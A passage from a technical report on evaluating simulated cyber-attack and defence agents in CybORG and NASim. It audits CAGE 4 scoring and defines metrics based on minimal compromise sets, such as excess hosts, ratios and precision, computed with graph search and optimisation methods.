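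Rice and colleagues count a request made at step $t$ for an action that lasts $d$ steps as executed if the record has the same agent completing the same action on the same host at step $t+d-1$. They first searched a wider window of steps, but this also picked up later actions on the same host and overstated the share of executed requests by four to five percentage points.

The same matching helps identify hosts compromised through phishing in CAGE 4. If a red session appears on a host at a step when no red exploit against that host finished, a simulated user probably let the attacker in, and the evaluator can put the host in a separate column.

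### Three counts when a defender can evict the attacker

A CybORG defender can throw the attacker off a host, so "how many hosts did it compromise?" has more than one answer. Let $c_{h,t}$ be 1 if the attacker holds host $h$ after step $t$ and 0 otherwise. Then

$$N_{\text{end}} = \sum_h c_{h,T}, \qquad N_{\text{ever}} = \sum_h \max_t c_{h,t}, \qquad N_{\text{steps}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \sum_h c_{h,t}.$$

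These are the hosts held at the end, the hosts ever held, and the host-steps held. Here are three invented attackers in a ten-step episode, with the starting foothold left out:

| Attacker | What happens | Held at the end | Ever held | Host-steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Takes one host at each of steps 2, 4, 6 and 8, and loses each one a step later | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| B | Takes one host at step 1 and keeps it | 1 | 1 | 10 |
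| C | Takes one host at each of steps 8, 9 and 10, and keeps them | 3 | 3 | 6 |

Which attacker is worst depends on the count used. C held the most machines at the end, A broke into the most, and B was present the longest.

The main figure for collateral compromise should be the number of hosts the agent ever held, because it matches the definition of a footprint and doesn't depend on how well the defender cleaned up. The end count makes A look harmless, although A broke into four machines and somebody had to restore them all. The end count is still useful to whoever takes over the network after the test. Host-steps measure exposure, meaning how long an intruder could have read or changed what was on the machines. CAGE 2's score includes a similar measure, because the defender loses points at every step for each machine on which red has root, except red's starting machine.

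The number of host-steps with the attacker present grows with the length of the episode, so it is easier to compare as a share of all host-steps. That share depends on which hosts are counted. In the CAGE 4 audit, with the KEEP defender, the attacker was present in 24.0% of host-steps across the whole network but 18.9% across the hosts the defenders were responsible for. Most of the gap presumably comes from the contractor's network, where the attacker starts and which no blue agent protects.

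Two further numbers are easy to save. One is how often the attacker retook a host it had lost, which the count of hosts ever held doesn't include. The other is the step at which the attacker reached its goal, because a CAGE episode continues after that and hosts compromised later can't have helped the attacker reach it.

### The CAGE 4 audit

Rice and colleagues built their logging tool to measure what a human supervisor adds to an automated defender, but found that they first had to ask what a CAGE 4 score measures. They examined the two defenders that other researchers use as references, which are also the two with released code and trained weights. KEEP, which placed fifth of 14 in the competition, uses a graph neural network, and H-MARL Expert uses a hierarchy of policies. Each experiment ran 100 episodes on the same 100 network seeds, so the researchers could compare two setups episode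 by episode. They used the standard attacker and a more aggressive one of their own, Wrecker, which gains root faster and spends more of its time disrupting hosts it already controls. Their copies of KEEP and H-MARL Expert scored −191.34 and −131.34, close to the published −193.68 and −129.53.

Their main finding concerns the dropped requests. A Restore costs the defending team one point, and the simulator charges that point even when it drops the request. Both reference defenders check whether an agent is busy before they ask it to do anything. Rice and colleagues switched the check off and ran the same policies again:

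| Defender | Score with the check | Score without it | Points lost | Extra Restore charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KEEP | −187.32 | −286.90 | 99.58 | 103.45 |
| H-MARL Expert | −136.43 | −282.41 | 145.98 | 145.98 |

For H-MARL Expert, the executed actions were identical step for step in all 100 episodes, but the defender's loss more than doubled because of requests that never ran.

Even with the check on, the charge for Restores makes up a large part of the score. KEEP requests about 77 Restores per episode, and the charge for them accounts for 41.4% of its loss. For H-MARL Expert, the charge accounts for 27.3% of the loss. The two defenders' scores differ by 50.89 points, of which 40.3 come from the difference in their Restore charges. The reward tables in the challenge's documentation don't list the charge.

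The dropped requests also led the researchers to a wrong conclusion. They had written a supervisor, a fixed rule that orders a Restore wherever the attacker is present, and at first it issued orders even when the agent was busy. Against Wrecker, KEEP executed 60.5% of these orders and H-MARL Expert 35.8%. The rule recovered 48.7% of the loss that Wrecker added for KEEP and 14.0% for H-MARL Expert, the hierarchical defender, so the researchers inferred that it was harder to direct. When they made the rule wait until the agent was idle, both defenders executed about 99% of the orders. The shares recovered rose to 67.3% for KEEP and 58.7% for H-MARL Expert, and their intervals overlap.

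A third problem is luck. The evaluation script fixes the random seed of the network but not that of the policy, which picks its actions partly at random. To see how much this matters, Rice and colleagues ran KEEP through the same 100 episodes with four different policy seeds. The scores of a single episode varied across seeds with a standard deviation of 59.39, while the episodes differed from one another by only 21.03. The policy's own draw therefore accounts for

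$$\frac{59.39^2}{59.39^2 + 21.03^2} \approx 88.9\%$$

of the variance in outcomes (95% interval 71.6% to 99.8%). Two runs of the same policy on the same 100 networks differed by as much as 14.9 points, about three times the gap between first and second place on the leaderboard. Training adds a further spread. Three retrained copies of KEEP ended between −316.72 and −189.97, with nothing but the training seed different between them.

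Finally, they measured recovery precision, the share of a defender's Restores that were correct. KEEP's precision is 45.6% if a correct Restore is one on a host where the attacker was present just before the Restore completed, and 71.6% if the host only needed to have an outstanding alert. Both figures are valid, but comparing one team's precision under the first definition with another's under the second would be meaningless. Their first attempt gave a precision of less than 1% because they read the true state after the step, when a successful Restore had already removed the attacker, so correct Restores were counted as errors.

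High precision didn't guarantee a good score either. A version of the supervisor with no limit on its orders reached 65.2% precision on the stricter criterion but finished 332.97 points behind KEEP, because it lost points for every order it issued. It issued about 402 orders per episode, of which about 74 ran.

Rice and colleagues also read five published tables that compare CAGE 4 agents. To compare numbers between tables, a reader needs the exact version of the agent, the sampling and spread, the scoring criterion and scenario, and the attacker. Each table omits at least one of these. Rice and colleagues also ask authors to state whether action counts refer to requests or to executed actions.

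### What carries over to attackers

These measurements cover only defenders, and some apply to attackers better than others. Dropped requests affect attackers too, because the same code handles every agent in the scenario. The standard red script avoids the problem by sleeping while it is busy. A learned attacker, or one driven by a language model, would lose its requests during the later steps of each exploit unless its designer added a similar check. Rice and colleagues infer this from the code and the action lengths. They didn't measure it because nobody has released such an attacker. They mention a 2026 evaluation of red-team agents by Shaikh and colleagues in which the attackers act at every step, but it is unclear from the published description whether those attackers check the flag.

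The simulator deducts points only for the Restore action, and this penalty doesn't apply to an attacker. A dropped request therefore doesn't change the attacker's score and can be detected only in the log.

The 88.9% applies to one defender's score against one attacker, not to an attacker's footprint. But the same cause affects any policy that picks actions at random, and an attacker's exploits in NASim can also fail by chance. The number of hosts compromised is therefore probably not much steadier from run to run, so an evaluator should run several policy seeds and save each one.

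Precision has almost the same problem when it is used to evaluate attackers. The share of compromised hosts that the goal required depends on whether the evaluator looks at the final state or the whole episode. Suppose the attacker pivots through one DMZ server, the defender restores it, and the attacker gets back in through another. In the final state, only the second server is compromised, and it looks necessary. Over the whole episode, the attacker compromised two servers, though one would have been enough if the defender had not evicted the attacker. Whether the second server counts as excess depends on whether the evaluator holds the attacker responsible for the eviction.

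## Working out which hosts the goal required

After logging every compromised host, an evaluator still has to decide which ones the agent needed. To do this, the evaluator searches the simulation's true state for the fewest hosts that would have been enough to reach the goal, using a map of which hosts can attack which others.

### The reachability graph

Security researchers have drawn attack graphs since Phillips and Swiler introduced the term in 1998. The survey *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (2013) describes how a program generates such a graph from templates of known attacks, a description of the system and a profile of the attacker. Each node represents a possible state of the system. The number of states grows very quickly with the size of the network, so later researchers found representations that grow only polynomially with the number of components. Counting hosts requires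 only a reachability graph, which is smaller still. Each node in it is a host, and an arrow from one host to another means that an attacker who holds the first can break into the second. *Modeling and Analysis of Stepping Stone Attacks* (Nicol and Mallapura, 2014) uses nearly the same graph but draws a separate arrow for every vulnerability.

NASim's *Creating Custom Scenarios* documents everything an evaluator needs to draw the arrows. One runs from host $u$ to host $v$ if a single service passes all of these tests:

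- The topology links the two subnets, or the hosts share one.
- The firewall between the subnets lets the service through in that direction.
- The firewall on $v$ itself doesn't refuse the service from $u$.
- $v$ runs the service, and the attacker has an exploit for it that works on $v$'s operating system.

The network topology alone is not enough to determine which hosts the goal required, as NASim's smallest scenario, "tiny", shows. It has three subnets with one host each. The topology links subnet 1, the only one that faces the internet, to both of the others, but the firewall blocks all traffic from subnet 1 to subnet 2, so an attacker can reach the host in subnet 2, (2, 0), only through the host in subnet 3, (3, 0). Both of these hosts are targets, so the agent must compromise all three hosts regardless of the firewall rules. If (2, 0) were the only target, the agent would still need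 all three, but the topology alone would imply that it needed only two.

Access levels make this slightly harder, because a sensitive host counts as taken only with root, and some moves from a pivot may need root too. The evaluator can split each host into a user node and a root node, then count one host for breaking in and none for escalating from user to root. *Graph models for Cybersecurity* (2023) describes host-compromised attack graphs, which already pair hosts with privilege levels. But these graphs keep only one of possibly many routes to each host, so they can leave out the combination of routes that uses the fewest hosts overall.

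With $H$ for the set of all hosts and $T$ for the sensitive ones, the minimal compromise set is any solution $M^*$ of

$$\min_{M \subseteq H} |M| \quad \text{subject to} \quad T \subseteq R(M),$$

where $R(M)$ is the part of $M$ that an attacker can take when it starts outside and pivots only through hosts in $M$. A set that meets the condition is sufficient. (The formula is a construction for this purpose, not a published metric.) In CAGE 2 the start is red's first machine instead of the internet, and that machine doesn't count towards $|M|$. The definition also assumes that the attacker keeps what it takes, so in CybORG the set describes what the goal would have required on an undefended network.

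### A ten-host network

The examples from here on use one invented network. It has two DMZ servers (D1, D2), five user machines (U1 to U5), two internal servers (S1, S2) and a database (B1). S1 and B1 are sensitive.

| An attacker on | can attack |
|---|---|
| the internet | D1, D2 |
| D1 or D2 | U1 to U5, S1, S2 |
| any of U1 to U5 | B1 |
| S1 or S2 | B1 |

Hosts in the same subnet can also attack each other, but this never reduces the number of hosts that must be compromised here. User access is enough to pivot. The minimal compromise sets are {D1, S1, B1} and {D2, S1, B1}. No smaller set works, because every attack must enter through the DMZ and neither target is in it.

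When there is one target, an evaluator can find the shortest path to it and count the hosts, but adding up the shortest paths to several targets can give the wrong number. Guo, Li and colleagues describe a widely used tool, BloodHound, in *Practical Fixed-Parameter Algorithms for Defending Active Directory Style Attack Graphs*. It generates the path with the fewest hops to the most powerful account in a Windows network. Real networks often have several such accounts, and the researchers merge them into one node because reaching any one of them gives the attacker what it wants. A NASim agent has to take every sensitive host, so the evaluator can't merge the targets.

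In the ten-host network, a shortest path to S1 is D1, S1, and a shortest path to B1 is D2, U1, B1. Together these paths use five hosts, though three would be enough to reach both targets. An evaluator who took those five as the baseline would find nothing wrong with an agent that unnecessarily broke into a second DMZ server and a user machine.

There are 2 shortest paths to S1 and 14 to B1 (two DMZ servers times seven middle hosts), which makes 28 pairs. Only 2 of these pairs use the minimum of three hosts, while 14 use four and 12 use five. If the path-finding code breaks ties at random, the baseline is too large by $\tfrac12 + \tfrac67 \approx 1.36$ hosts on average, so the paths have to be optimised jointly.

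### Exhaustive search on small networks

The safest method is to try every set, beginning with the sensitive hosts alone and adding more until something works.

```
minimal_sets(graph, start, hosts, targets):
    others = hosts - targets
    for extra in 0, 1, 2, ..., size(others):
        found = []
        for pivots in every choice of `extra` hosts from others:
            M = targets + pivots
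            if reachable(graph, start, inside=M) contains all targets:
                found.append(M)
        if found is not empty:
            return found            # every smallest set
    return none                     # the goal cannot be reached
```

In the ten-host network, the first round tests {S1, B1}, which fails because the internet can't reach either host. The second round tests eight sets, one for each remaining host, and the two with a DMZ server succeed, so the search ends after nine checks. The function returns all the smallest successful sets because the evaluator should compare an agent that came in through D2 with the set that contains D2.

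The number of candidate sets doubles with every extra host, but the search usually stops long before it has tried them all. NASim's *Benchmark Scenarios* lists networks of 3 to 95 hosts. With two targets, a 16-host network has 16,384 candidate sets, which a laptop can check quickly, and a 95-host network has about $10^{28}$. If the smallest set in the 95-host network includes no more than five pivots, however, the search ends after at most 55 million checks, which is slow in Python but possible.

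The search is faster when some hosts are interchangeable. U1 to U5 have the same arrows in and out, so no smallest set needs more than one of them, and the search can keep one to represent all five. The same is true of D1 and D2. This leaves three ordinary hosts to try instead of eight.

### A directed Steiner tree for larger networks

Computer scientists call the general problem the directed Steiner tree problem. Given a directed graph, a starting node (the root) and a list of required nodes (the terminals), the problem is to find the tree with the lowest total weight that leads from the root to every terminal. The tree may pass through other nodes. Here the root is the internet and the terminals are the sensitive hosts. Every host in a tree has exactly one incoming arrow, so if each arrow has weight 1, the total weight is the number of hosts compromised.

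Finding a minimal compromise set is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every large instance in reasonable time. *CloudLens* (2024) contains a short proof for attacks on cloud accounts, and the same idea works for hosts. It starts from set cover, a known hard problem of picking the fewest groups that together include every item on a list. Each group becomes a pivot host reachable from the internet, each item becomes a sensitive host, and each pivot can be used to attack the sensitive hosts in its group. The smallest compromise set then consists of all the sensitive hosts plus the pivots for the fewest groups that cover the list, so a fast method for finding it would also solve set cover quickly.

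The difficulty here comes from several targets sharing pivots. Nicol and Mallapura found another source that appears even with one target. They note that ordinary shortest-path algorithms find the easiest route when each step takes a fixed amount of effort. But an attacker who has written an exploit for one server can reuse it on the next with little effort, and one who sets off an alarm may find later steps harder. When the effort a step takes depends on earlier steps, finding the easiest route is NP-hard. Counting hosts avoids this problem because each new host adds one to the footprint, regardless of the earlier steps.

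Guo and colleagues make a point about hard problems that is useful here. An algorithm can take exponential time in one number and only polynomial time in the size of the network, and if that number is small in practice, the hardness hardly matters. For Steiner trees the number is $k$, the count of sensitive hosts, and the standard exact method is a dynamic program known as the Dreyfus–Wagner algorithm. Let $C(v, A)$ be the fewest further hosts that an attacker on $v$ has to compromise to hold all the targets in $A$. Then $C(t, \{t\}) = 0$ for each target $t$, and otherwise

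$$C(v,A) = \min\Big\{ \min_{\emptyset \ne B \subsetneq A} \big[ C(v,B) + C(v, A \setminus B) \big],\; \min_{v \to w} \big[ 1 + C(w,A) \big] \Big\}.$$

The attacker either splits the remaining targets into two groups and pursues both from where it is, or moves to a neighbouring host $w$, which adds one to $C$. In the ten-host network, $C(\text{S1}, \{\text{B1}\}) = 1$, so $C(\text{S1}, \{\text{S1}, \text{B1}\}) = 0 + 1 = 1$. For the same targets, $C$ is 2 from D1, one step back, and 3 from the internet, one step further back.

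The dynamic program's work per host grows roughly as $3^k$, where $k$ is the number of sensitive hosts. NASimJax's 40-host networks average six sensitive hosts, which gives 729 combinations per host. The 83-host network of Hassan and colleagues has 39, which gives about $4 \times 10^{18}$, far too many to compute. Exhaustive search may work better on that network, because the sensitive hosts can serve as pivots for one another and the attacker may need few of the 44 ordinary hosts. Trying every set of up to five ordinary hosts takes about 1.2 million checks.

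If neither method finishes, the evaluator can write the problem as an integer program and give it to a standard solver. Let $x_h$ be 1 if host $h$ is in the set and 0 if not, and imagine sending one unit of flow from the start to each target $t$, with $f^t_{uv}$ for the amount that passes along the arrow from $u$ to $v$:

$$\min \sum_h x_h \quad \text{s.t.} \quad \sum_u f^t_{uh} - \sum_v f^t_{hv} = [h = t], \qquad \sum_u f^t_{uh} \le x_h, \qquad f \ge 0.$$

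The constraints hold for every target $t$ and every host $h$, where $[h=t]$ is 1 when $h$ is the target and 0 otherwise. Flow can enter only hosts in the set, so a solution always contains a working route to each target. If the solver reaches its time limit, it still returns the best set it has found and a lower bound on the true minimum.

The dynamic program and the integer program each return one smallest set of hosts, which may not be the one closest to what the agent did. Giving each host that the agent compromised a weight of 1 and every other host a weight of $1 + \varepsilon$ fixes this, provided that $\varepsilon$ is less than one divided by the number of hosts. The set with the lowest total weight is then still a smallest set, and no other smallest set contains more of the hosts that the agent compromised.

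Approximation is a last resort because any error makes the baseline too large and so understates the agent's excess. Taking the union of separate shortest paths to the $k$ targets never uses more than $k$ times the minimum, because no single path is longer than the whole optimal tree. A better heuristic adds the targets one at a time and counts only the hosts not already taken. In the ten-host network this finds the optimum if it starts with S1, but if it starts with B1 and happens to go through U1, it ends with four hosts. Theorists have much stronger guarantees for large $k$, though these don't help an evaluator with two targets. *Quasi-Polynomial Algorithms for Submodular Tree Orienteering and Other Directed Network Design Problems* (2018) reports that the first algorithm to run in quasi-polynomial time (slower than polynomial, far faster than exponential) came within a factor of $O(\log^3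 k)$ of the minimum. *$O(\log^2k/\log\log{k})$-Approximation Algorithm for Directed Steiner Tree* (2018) improved the factor to the one in its title. There is little room for further improvement, since a special case of the problem is hard to approximate within $\log^{2-\epsilon} k$.

Some simulated attacks don't fit a tree. Suppose that the database opens only to someone who has stolen one password from S1 and another from U1. (Becker and colleagues' attackers can steal credentials, but the two-password rule is invented.) The attacker then needs both hosts, which a tree's arrows can't express. An AND/OR graph can, and *MaxSAT Evaluation 2019* (2019) poses the search on such graphs as a MaxSAT problem, in which a solver has to satisfy every hard condition and keep the total weight of the soft conditions it breaks as low as possible. Here the hard condition is that the attacker reaches its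 goal. Each host also has a soft condition that it stays uncompromised, weighted by the effort of compromising it. The benchmark's example is an industrial controller that needs the output of one software agent and a reading from either of two sensors. The attack with the lowest total weight, 4, disables both sensors. Disabling the software agent would also work and takes only one component, so that component must have a weight above 4. To count hosts instead of effort, the evaluator has to set every weight to 1.

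### Smallest sets and sets with no removable host

A simpler test than any of these would be to check, for each compromised host, whether the attack would still have worked without it. If removing any single host would have made the attack fail, the agent arguably took nothing unnecessary. However, a set of hosts can pass this test without being the smallest set that would have worked.

In the ten-host network the two conditions agree, because every sufficient set contains S1, B1 and a DMZ server, and those three are enough. The conditions disagree if two rules change so that D1 can reach only the user machines and user machines can attack servers. An agent that takes D1, U1, S1 and B1 has then used four hosts, and none can be removed, because without D1 it can't get in and without U1 it can't get from D1 to S1. But an agent that entered through D2 would have needed only three.

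The result also depends on the order in which the evaluator removes hosts from the list. Suppose the agent in the changed network has compromised D1, D2, U1, S1 and B1. An evaluator who removes D2 first is left with the four-host set and can remove nothing more. One who removes D1 first can also remove U1, leaving three hosts.

The literature on attack trees, which break an attacker's goal down into smaller steps, makes the same distinction. A minimal attack is one with no unnecessary step, and several minimal attacks of different sizes can exist. *Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (2022) proves that finding the smallest of them is NP-hard when branches of the tree share steps. Finding a set with no removable host takes only one reachability check per host.

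The removable-host test is still useful for checking whether the agent compromised hosts that its chosen route didn't need. Comparison with the minimal compromise set also counts hosts that a better route would have avoided. This is the right standard for the network's owner, who has to clean up the fourth machine whether or not the agent's route went through it.

### NASim's minimum hops and score upper bound

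NASim has two functions that appear to do this already. According to its documentation, `get_minimum_hops` returns the minimum number of hosts that an attacker must traverse to reach all sensitive hosts from the initial state. `get_score_upper_bound` returns a theoretical maximum for the total reward. The calculation assumes that the agent exploits every sensitive host and one host in each subnet on the shortest route to them, that every action costs 1, and that the agent can exploit each sensitive host from any connected subnet. The documentation calls the result an upper bound because the last assumption may be false.

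For the ten-host network this recipe gives three hosts (one in the DMZ, S1 and B1), which is correct. If the database's own firewall blocks connections from S1, the links between subnets don't change and the recipe still gives three, but the attacker now needs either S2 or a user machine to reach B1, so the true minimum is four. The minimum also rises when the agent has targets in both the server and user subnets and no single DMZ host can reach both, or when a pivot suggested by the topology has nothing the attacker can exploit. In these cases, an evaluator who used the subnet count would count hosts the agent couldn't avoid as collateral.

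`get_minimum_hops` might also overcount the required hosts when a network branches. The documentation doesn't explain how the function handles branches, but if it counts hops along one continuous route, it would count a shared pivot again each time the route doubled back through it. Comparing the function with exhaustive search on a few small networks would show whether this happens.

The score bound is looser than the host count because compromising a host can take several actions. "Tiny" has two targets worth 100 each and three hosts, so the recipe gives $200 - 3 = 197$. NASim added the reward for discovering hosts to the bound in version 0.7, but discovery seems to earn no reward in this scenario, since the reported means for a random agent, 108.02 steps and a return of 91.98, add up to exactly 200. The only exploit in "tiny" gives user access, so an agent needs three exploits, two escalations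 and a subnet scan, and its best possible return is 194. NASim's developers may have had this gap in mind in version 0.12.0, when they renamed the function from `get_minimum_actions` to its present name.

Even when the numbers are correct, each function returns only how many hosts the goal required, not which ones. If an agent compromised five hosts and three were enough, an evaluator can't tell from that number which two were unnecessary.

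### When the agent cannot know which host matters

So far the baseline has belonged to someone who can see the whole network. The agent usually can't. Suppose that S1 and S2 look identical from outside, run the same services, and reveal which of them is the target only once the agent has broken in. NASim has worked much like this since version 0.9.0, in which an agent observes a host's value when it gains any access there. The agent has no reason to prefer either server, and the best it can do after D1 is to guess:

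| First server attacked | Probability | Hosts compromised | Excess hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | ½ | D1, S1, B1 | 0 |
| S2 | ½ | D1, S2, S1, B1 | 1 |

The average is 0.5 excess hosts. No policy that always reaches the goal can do better, since nothing else in the network gives the target away. With $m$ identical hosts of which $t$ are targets, the same reasoning gives an average of

$$\frac{t\,(m-t)}{t+1}$$

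excess hosts. The agent ends up compromising an ordinary host unless that host comes after all $t$ targets in its order of attack, which has a probability of $1/(t+1)$. For five identical user machines with one target among them, the average is 2.

There are therefore two baselines. The full-knowledge baseline is $|M^*|$, which is 3 here. The same-information baseline, $B_{\text{info}}$, is the lowest average footprint of any policy that sees only what the agent sees and still reaches the goal every time, which is 3.5. (Without the second condition, an agent that did nothing would set the record.) The agent's average footprint $\bar F$ then splits as

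$$\bar F - |M^*| = \underbrace{\big(B_{\text{info}} - |M^*|\big)}_{\text{cost of not knowing}} + \underbrace{\big(\bar F - B_{\text{info}}\big)}_{\text{the agent's own excess}}.$$

If an agent compromises 4.2 hosts on average, that is 1.2 more than the full-knowledge baseline. Of that excess, 0.5 was unavoidable and 0.7 resulted from the agent's own choices.

The same-information baseline is fairer because it doesn't count bad luck against the agent. It also separates the 0.7, which better training can reduce, from the 0.5, which only better information can reduce. But it depends on what the evaluator thinks the agent knew, and two evaluators may disagree about that. The full-knowledge baseline depends only on the network, and it measures what the network's owner cares about, because S2 needs cleaning up whether the agent was careless or unlucky. The full-knowledge figure should be the main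 one, with the same-information figure beside it.

Establishing what an agent knows takes some care. According to NASim's *Sim-to-Real Gap Considerations*, the agent's list of actions includes the address of every host, even in partially observable mode, so it knows how many machines there are before scanning anything. If S1 runs a service that S2 doesn't, a scan distinguishes them without compromising either, and the 0.5 disappears, provided the agent knows what the target should look like. An agent can also gain information from training. NASim's static scenarios are identical every time they load, so an agent that has practised on one for thousands of episodes has probably learned where the targets are. On such a network the same-information baseline is close to the full-knowledge one, and a lack of information can hardly explain why an agent still breaks into S2.

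### Estimating the same-information baseline

On a small network the evaluator can compute this baseline exactly, by listing the possibilities that the agent can't tell apart and choosing the best action after each discovery. In the example there are two, and the calculation is

$$B_{\text{info}} = \underbrace{1}_{\text{D1}} + \underbrace{1}_{\text{a server}} + \underbrace{\tfrac12 \cdot 1}_{\text{right: B1}} + \underbrace{\tfrac12 \cdot 2}_{\text{wrong: S1, B1}} = 3.5.$$

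This doesn't scale, because the problem is at least as hard as the Steiner tree problem, which is the special case where the agent knows everything. Chance makes related problems harder. *Enhancing Network Resilience through Machine Learning-powered Graph Combinatorial Optimization* (2023) includes a proof that an attacker's optimal policy is #P-hard to compute (at least as hard as counting all the solutions of an NP problem) when each step of the attack may fail. *Security Games on Series-Parallel Attack Graphs with Adaptive Attackers* (2026) covers an attacker who can abandon a half-finished attack, try somewhere else and come back. The optimal value is NP-hard to compute, in the weak sense, on networks that combine groups of obstacles where one breach is enough with groups where the attacker has to breach all of them. Neither result is about counting hosts. In NASim a failed exploit uses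 up a step but compromises no host, and the agent can try again, so luck with exploits matters less here unless the step limit is tight.

The practical course is to estimate the baseline with a planner:

1. Write down what the agent knows at the start, such as the addresses and the rules by which the scenario places its targets.
2. Draw many networks that fit that knowledge, and discard those that contradict what the agent observes as the episode goes on.
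3. Let a planning algorithm choose each action by simulating it on the remaining networks, with a penalty of one for every newly compromised host and a large reward for the goal.
4. Run the planner on the evaluation networks and average the number of hosts it compromises.

NASim's `generative_step` is convenient for the third step, but a planner that calls it on the environment's real current state is using information it shouldn't have, and will go straight to S1. Each sampled network should have its own environment, because the firewall rules and the list of targets are part of the scenario, not the state.

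An evaluator could also train a reference agent on the same observations, with a penalty for breaking into ordinary hosts. A penalty in the wrapper can apply at the first access of any kind. NASim's scenario files also accept negative host values, but the agent collects a sensitive host's value only when it gains root, and the documentation suggests that other values work the same way. If so, an agent penalized through host values might learn to stop at user access on ordinary hosts.

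Either way, the estimate comes from a policy that may not be optimal, so the true baseline is probably somewhat lower and the estimate favors the agent. The average of $|M^*|$ over the same networks is a lower bound, because no policy can do better than one with full knowledge of the network. If the estimate is close to this bound, the evaluator knows the baseline well enough, but if they are three hosts apart, a better planner may be worth using.

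### Why generated networks need a new baseline each time

A fixed scenario needs only one baseline, but NASimJax draws a new network for each episode, so the number of hosts that the goal requires changes. Simon and colleagues mark each host as sensitive independently with a fixed probability, which is 0.15 on their 40-host networks. Before the generator's checks that the network is solvable, this gives a mean of 6 sensitive hosts and a standard deviation of about 2.3, so one network may have three targets and the next nine. The links between subnets are also random and may run in only one direction. Some subnets are unreachable and drop out of the episode.

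Small changes are enough. One of the training methods in the paper mutates existing networks by moving a sensitive flag, flipping a link between subnets, changing an operating system, or adding or removing a service or process. Here is what two such changes do to the ten-host network when an agent takes the same four hosts, D1, U1, B1 and S1, in that order:

| Network | Minimal compromise set | Excess hosts |
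|---|---|---|
| Original | {D1, S1, B1} | 1 (U1) |
| Link from servers to database removed | {D1, U1, S1, B1} | 0 |
| B1's sensitive flag moved to D1 | {D1, S1} | 2 (U1, B1) |

An average baseline for the whole generator would be simpler, but it gives the right average difference if the agent succeeds in every episode and the wrong one if it fails in some. Suppose that half the networks require three hosts and half require nine, for an average of six. An agent that solves only the easy half, and never compromises an unneeded host, has an average footprint of three in its successful episodes. Measured against six, it appears to have compromised fewer hosts than the minimum. Both of NASimJax's baseline algorithms failed on most of the 40-host networks. The networks they solved are probably the smaller ones, so this error could be large.

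The extra computation is modest. Simon and colleagues test each policy on 50 networks at each of five densities, or 250 networks for each network size. They use the same 250 for every policy, so the evaluator can compute the minimal sets once from the saved seeds and reuse them.

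## Counting excess hosts and excess privileges

After finding the minimal compromise sets for a network, an evaluator compares them with the hosts and privileges the agent took. The host and privilege formulas below were constructed for this report, and only the blast-radius formulas near the end come from a published paper. The examples use the ten-host network again, where the targets are S1 and B1 and the minimal compromise sets are {D1, S1, B1} and {D2, S1, B1}.

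### Excess hosts in four episodes

Let $C$ be the set of hosts that the agent held at any point in the episode, leaving out a starting foothold, and let $\mathcal{M}$ be the collection of all minimal compromise sets. The number of excess hosts is

$$E = \min_{M \in \mathcal{M}} |C \setminus M|.$$

For each minimal set, the evaluator removes its hosts from the list of compromised hosts and counts those that remain, then keeps the smallest count.

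| Episode | Hosts compromised | Goal reached | Left without {D1, S1, B1} | Left without {D2, S1, B1} | Excess hosts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | D1, S1, B1 | yes | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B | D1, D2, U1, S1, B1 | yes | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| C | all ten | yes | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| D | D2, U1, U2 | no | 3 | 2 | 2 |

It is tempting to skip the sets and subtract the minimum, 3, from the number of compromised hosts. That works for A, B and C, but it gives episode D a score of 0, the same as the perfect attack in A. With $m$ for the size of a minimal set, the reason is that

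$$|C| - m = |C \setminus M| - |M \setminus C|.$$

In episode D the agent compromised two hosts it didn't need (U1 and U2) and missed two it did need (S1 and B1), so subtracting the number of hosts needed from the number compromised gives an excess of zero. An agent that compromised nothing would score −3, better than any successful attack, so this measure makes the agents that fail most often appear to cause the least collateral compromise.

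$E$ also never falls during an attack, because compromising another host can't reduce the number of compromised hosts outside any given minimal set. $E$ for a failed episode is therefore a lower bound on what the agent would have scored if it had continued. The evaluator can also compute $E$ after every step. If the agent in episode B took its hosts in the order listed, its excess went 0, 1, 2, 2, 2, so all of the excess came before the agent touched a target. $E$ doesn't show which DMZ server was unneeded in that episode, since either would have been enough.

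### Detours and evictions

In the ten-host network every successful attack contains a whole minimal set, but on other networks an agent can succeed by a longer route that leaves out part of every minimal set. Under the changed rules from the previous section, D1 can reach only the user machines, user machines can attack servers, and the only minimal set is {D2, S1, B1}. An agent that goes through D1 and U1 to S1 and B1 has an $E$ of 2, because D1 and U1 are outside that set. But it compromises only one machine more than the minimum, because it skips D2.

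An evaluator who wants the "one more than the minimum" figure, but without the false zero for episode D, can use a second count, here named the overshoot. Let $c(C)$ be the fewest further hosts that the agent would have to compromise to finish the attack from where it stopped. Then

$$O = |C| + c(C) - m.$$

The overshoot is $4 + 0 - 3 = 1$ for the detour and $3 + 2 - 3 = 2$ for episode D. It can't exceed $E$, because an attacker can always finish by taking the rest of a minimal set. I think most evaluators would agree that $E$ is the better headline number, because each unit stands for a machine that somebody can name, or at least narrow down to a pair. The overshoot is closer to the amount of extra clean-up.

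The function $c$ can also show whether an eviction in CybORG caused an excess host. Suppose an attacker loses D1 to a restore, gets back in through D2, and then takes S1 and B1. It has held four hosts, so $E$ is 1. To find the cause, the evaluator can track $c$ at each step and count a newly taken host only if it brings the attacker no closer to the goal. Here $c$ falls from 3 to 2 when the attacker takes D1, returns to 3 when the defender restores it, and falls by one with each of the remaining captures. None of the four hosts counts, so the excess host resulted from the eviction.

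### Ratios, shares and precision

A raw count is hard to compare between a network that requires three hosts and one that requires nine. There are three obvious ways to scale it, with $N$ for the number of hosts in the network:

$$\text{excess ratio} = \frac{E}{m}, \qquad \text{avoidable share} = \frac{E}{N - m}, \qquad \text{precision} = 1 - \frac{E}{|C|}.$$

| Episode | Excess hosts | Excess ratio | Avoidable share | Precision |
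|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| B | 2 | 0.67 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| C | 7 | 2.33 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| D | 2 | 0.67 | 0.29 | 0.33 |

The excess ratio is the number of unneeded break-ins divided by the number of necessary ones. It overstates the harm from short attacks. One extra laptop gives a ratio of 1 if the goal required a single host and 0.11 if it required nine, although the owner has one laptop to rebuild in either case.

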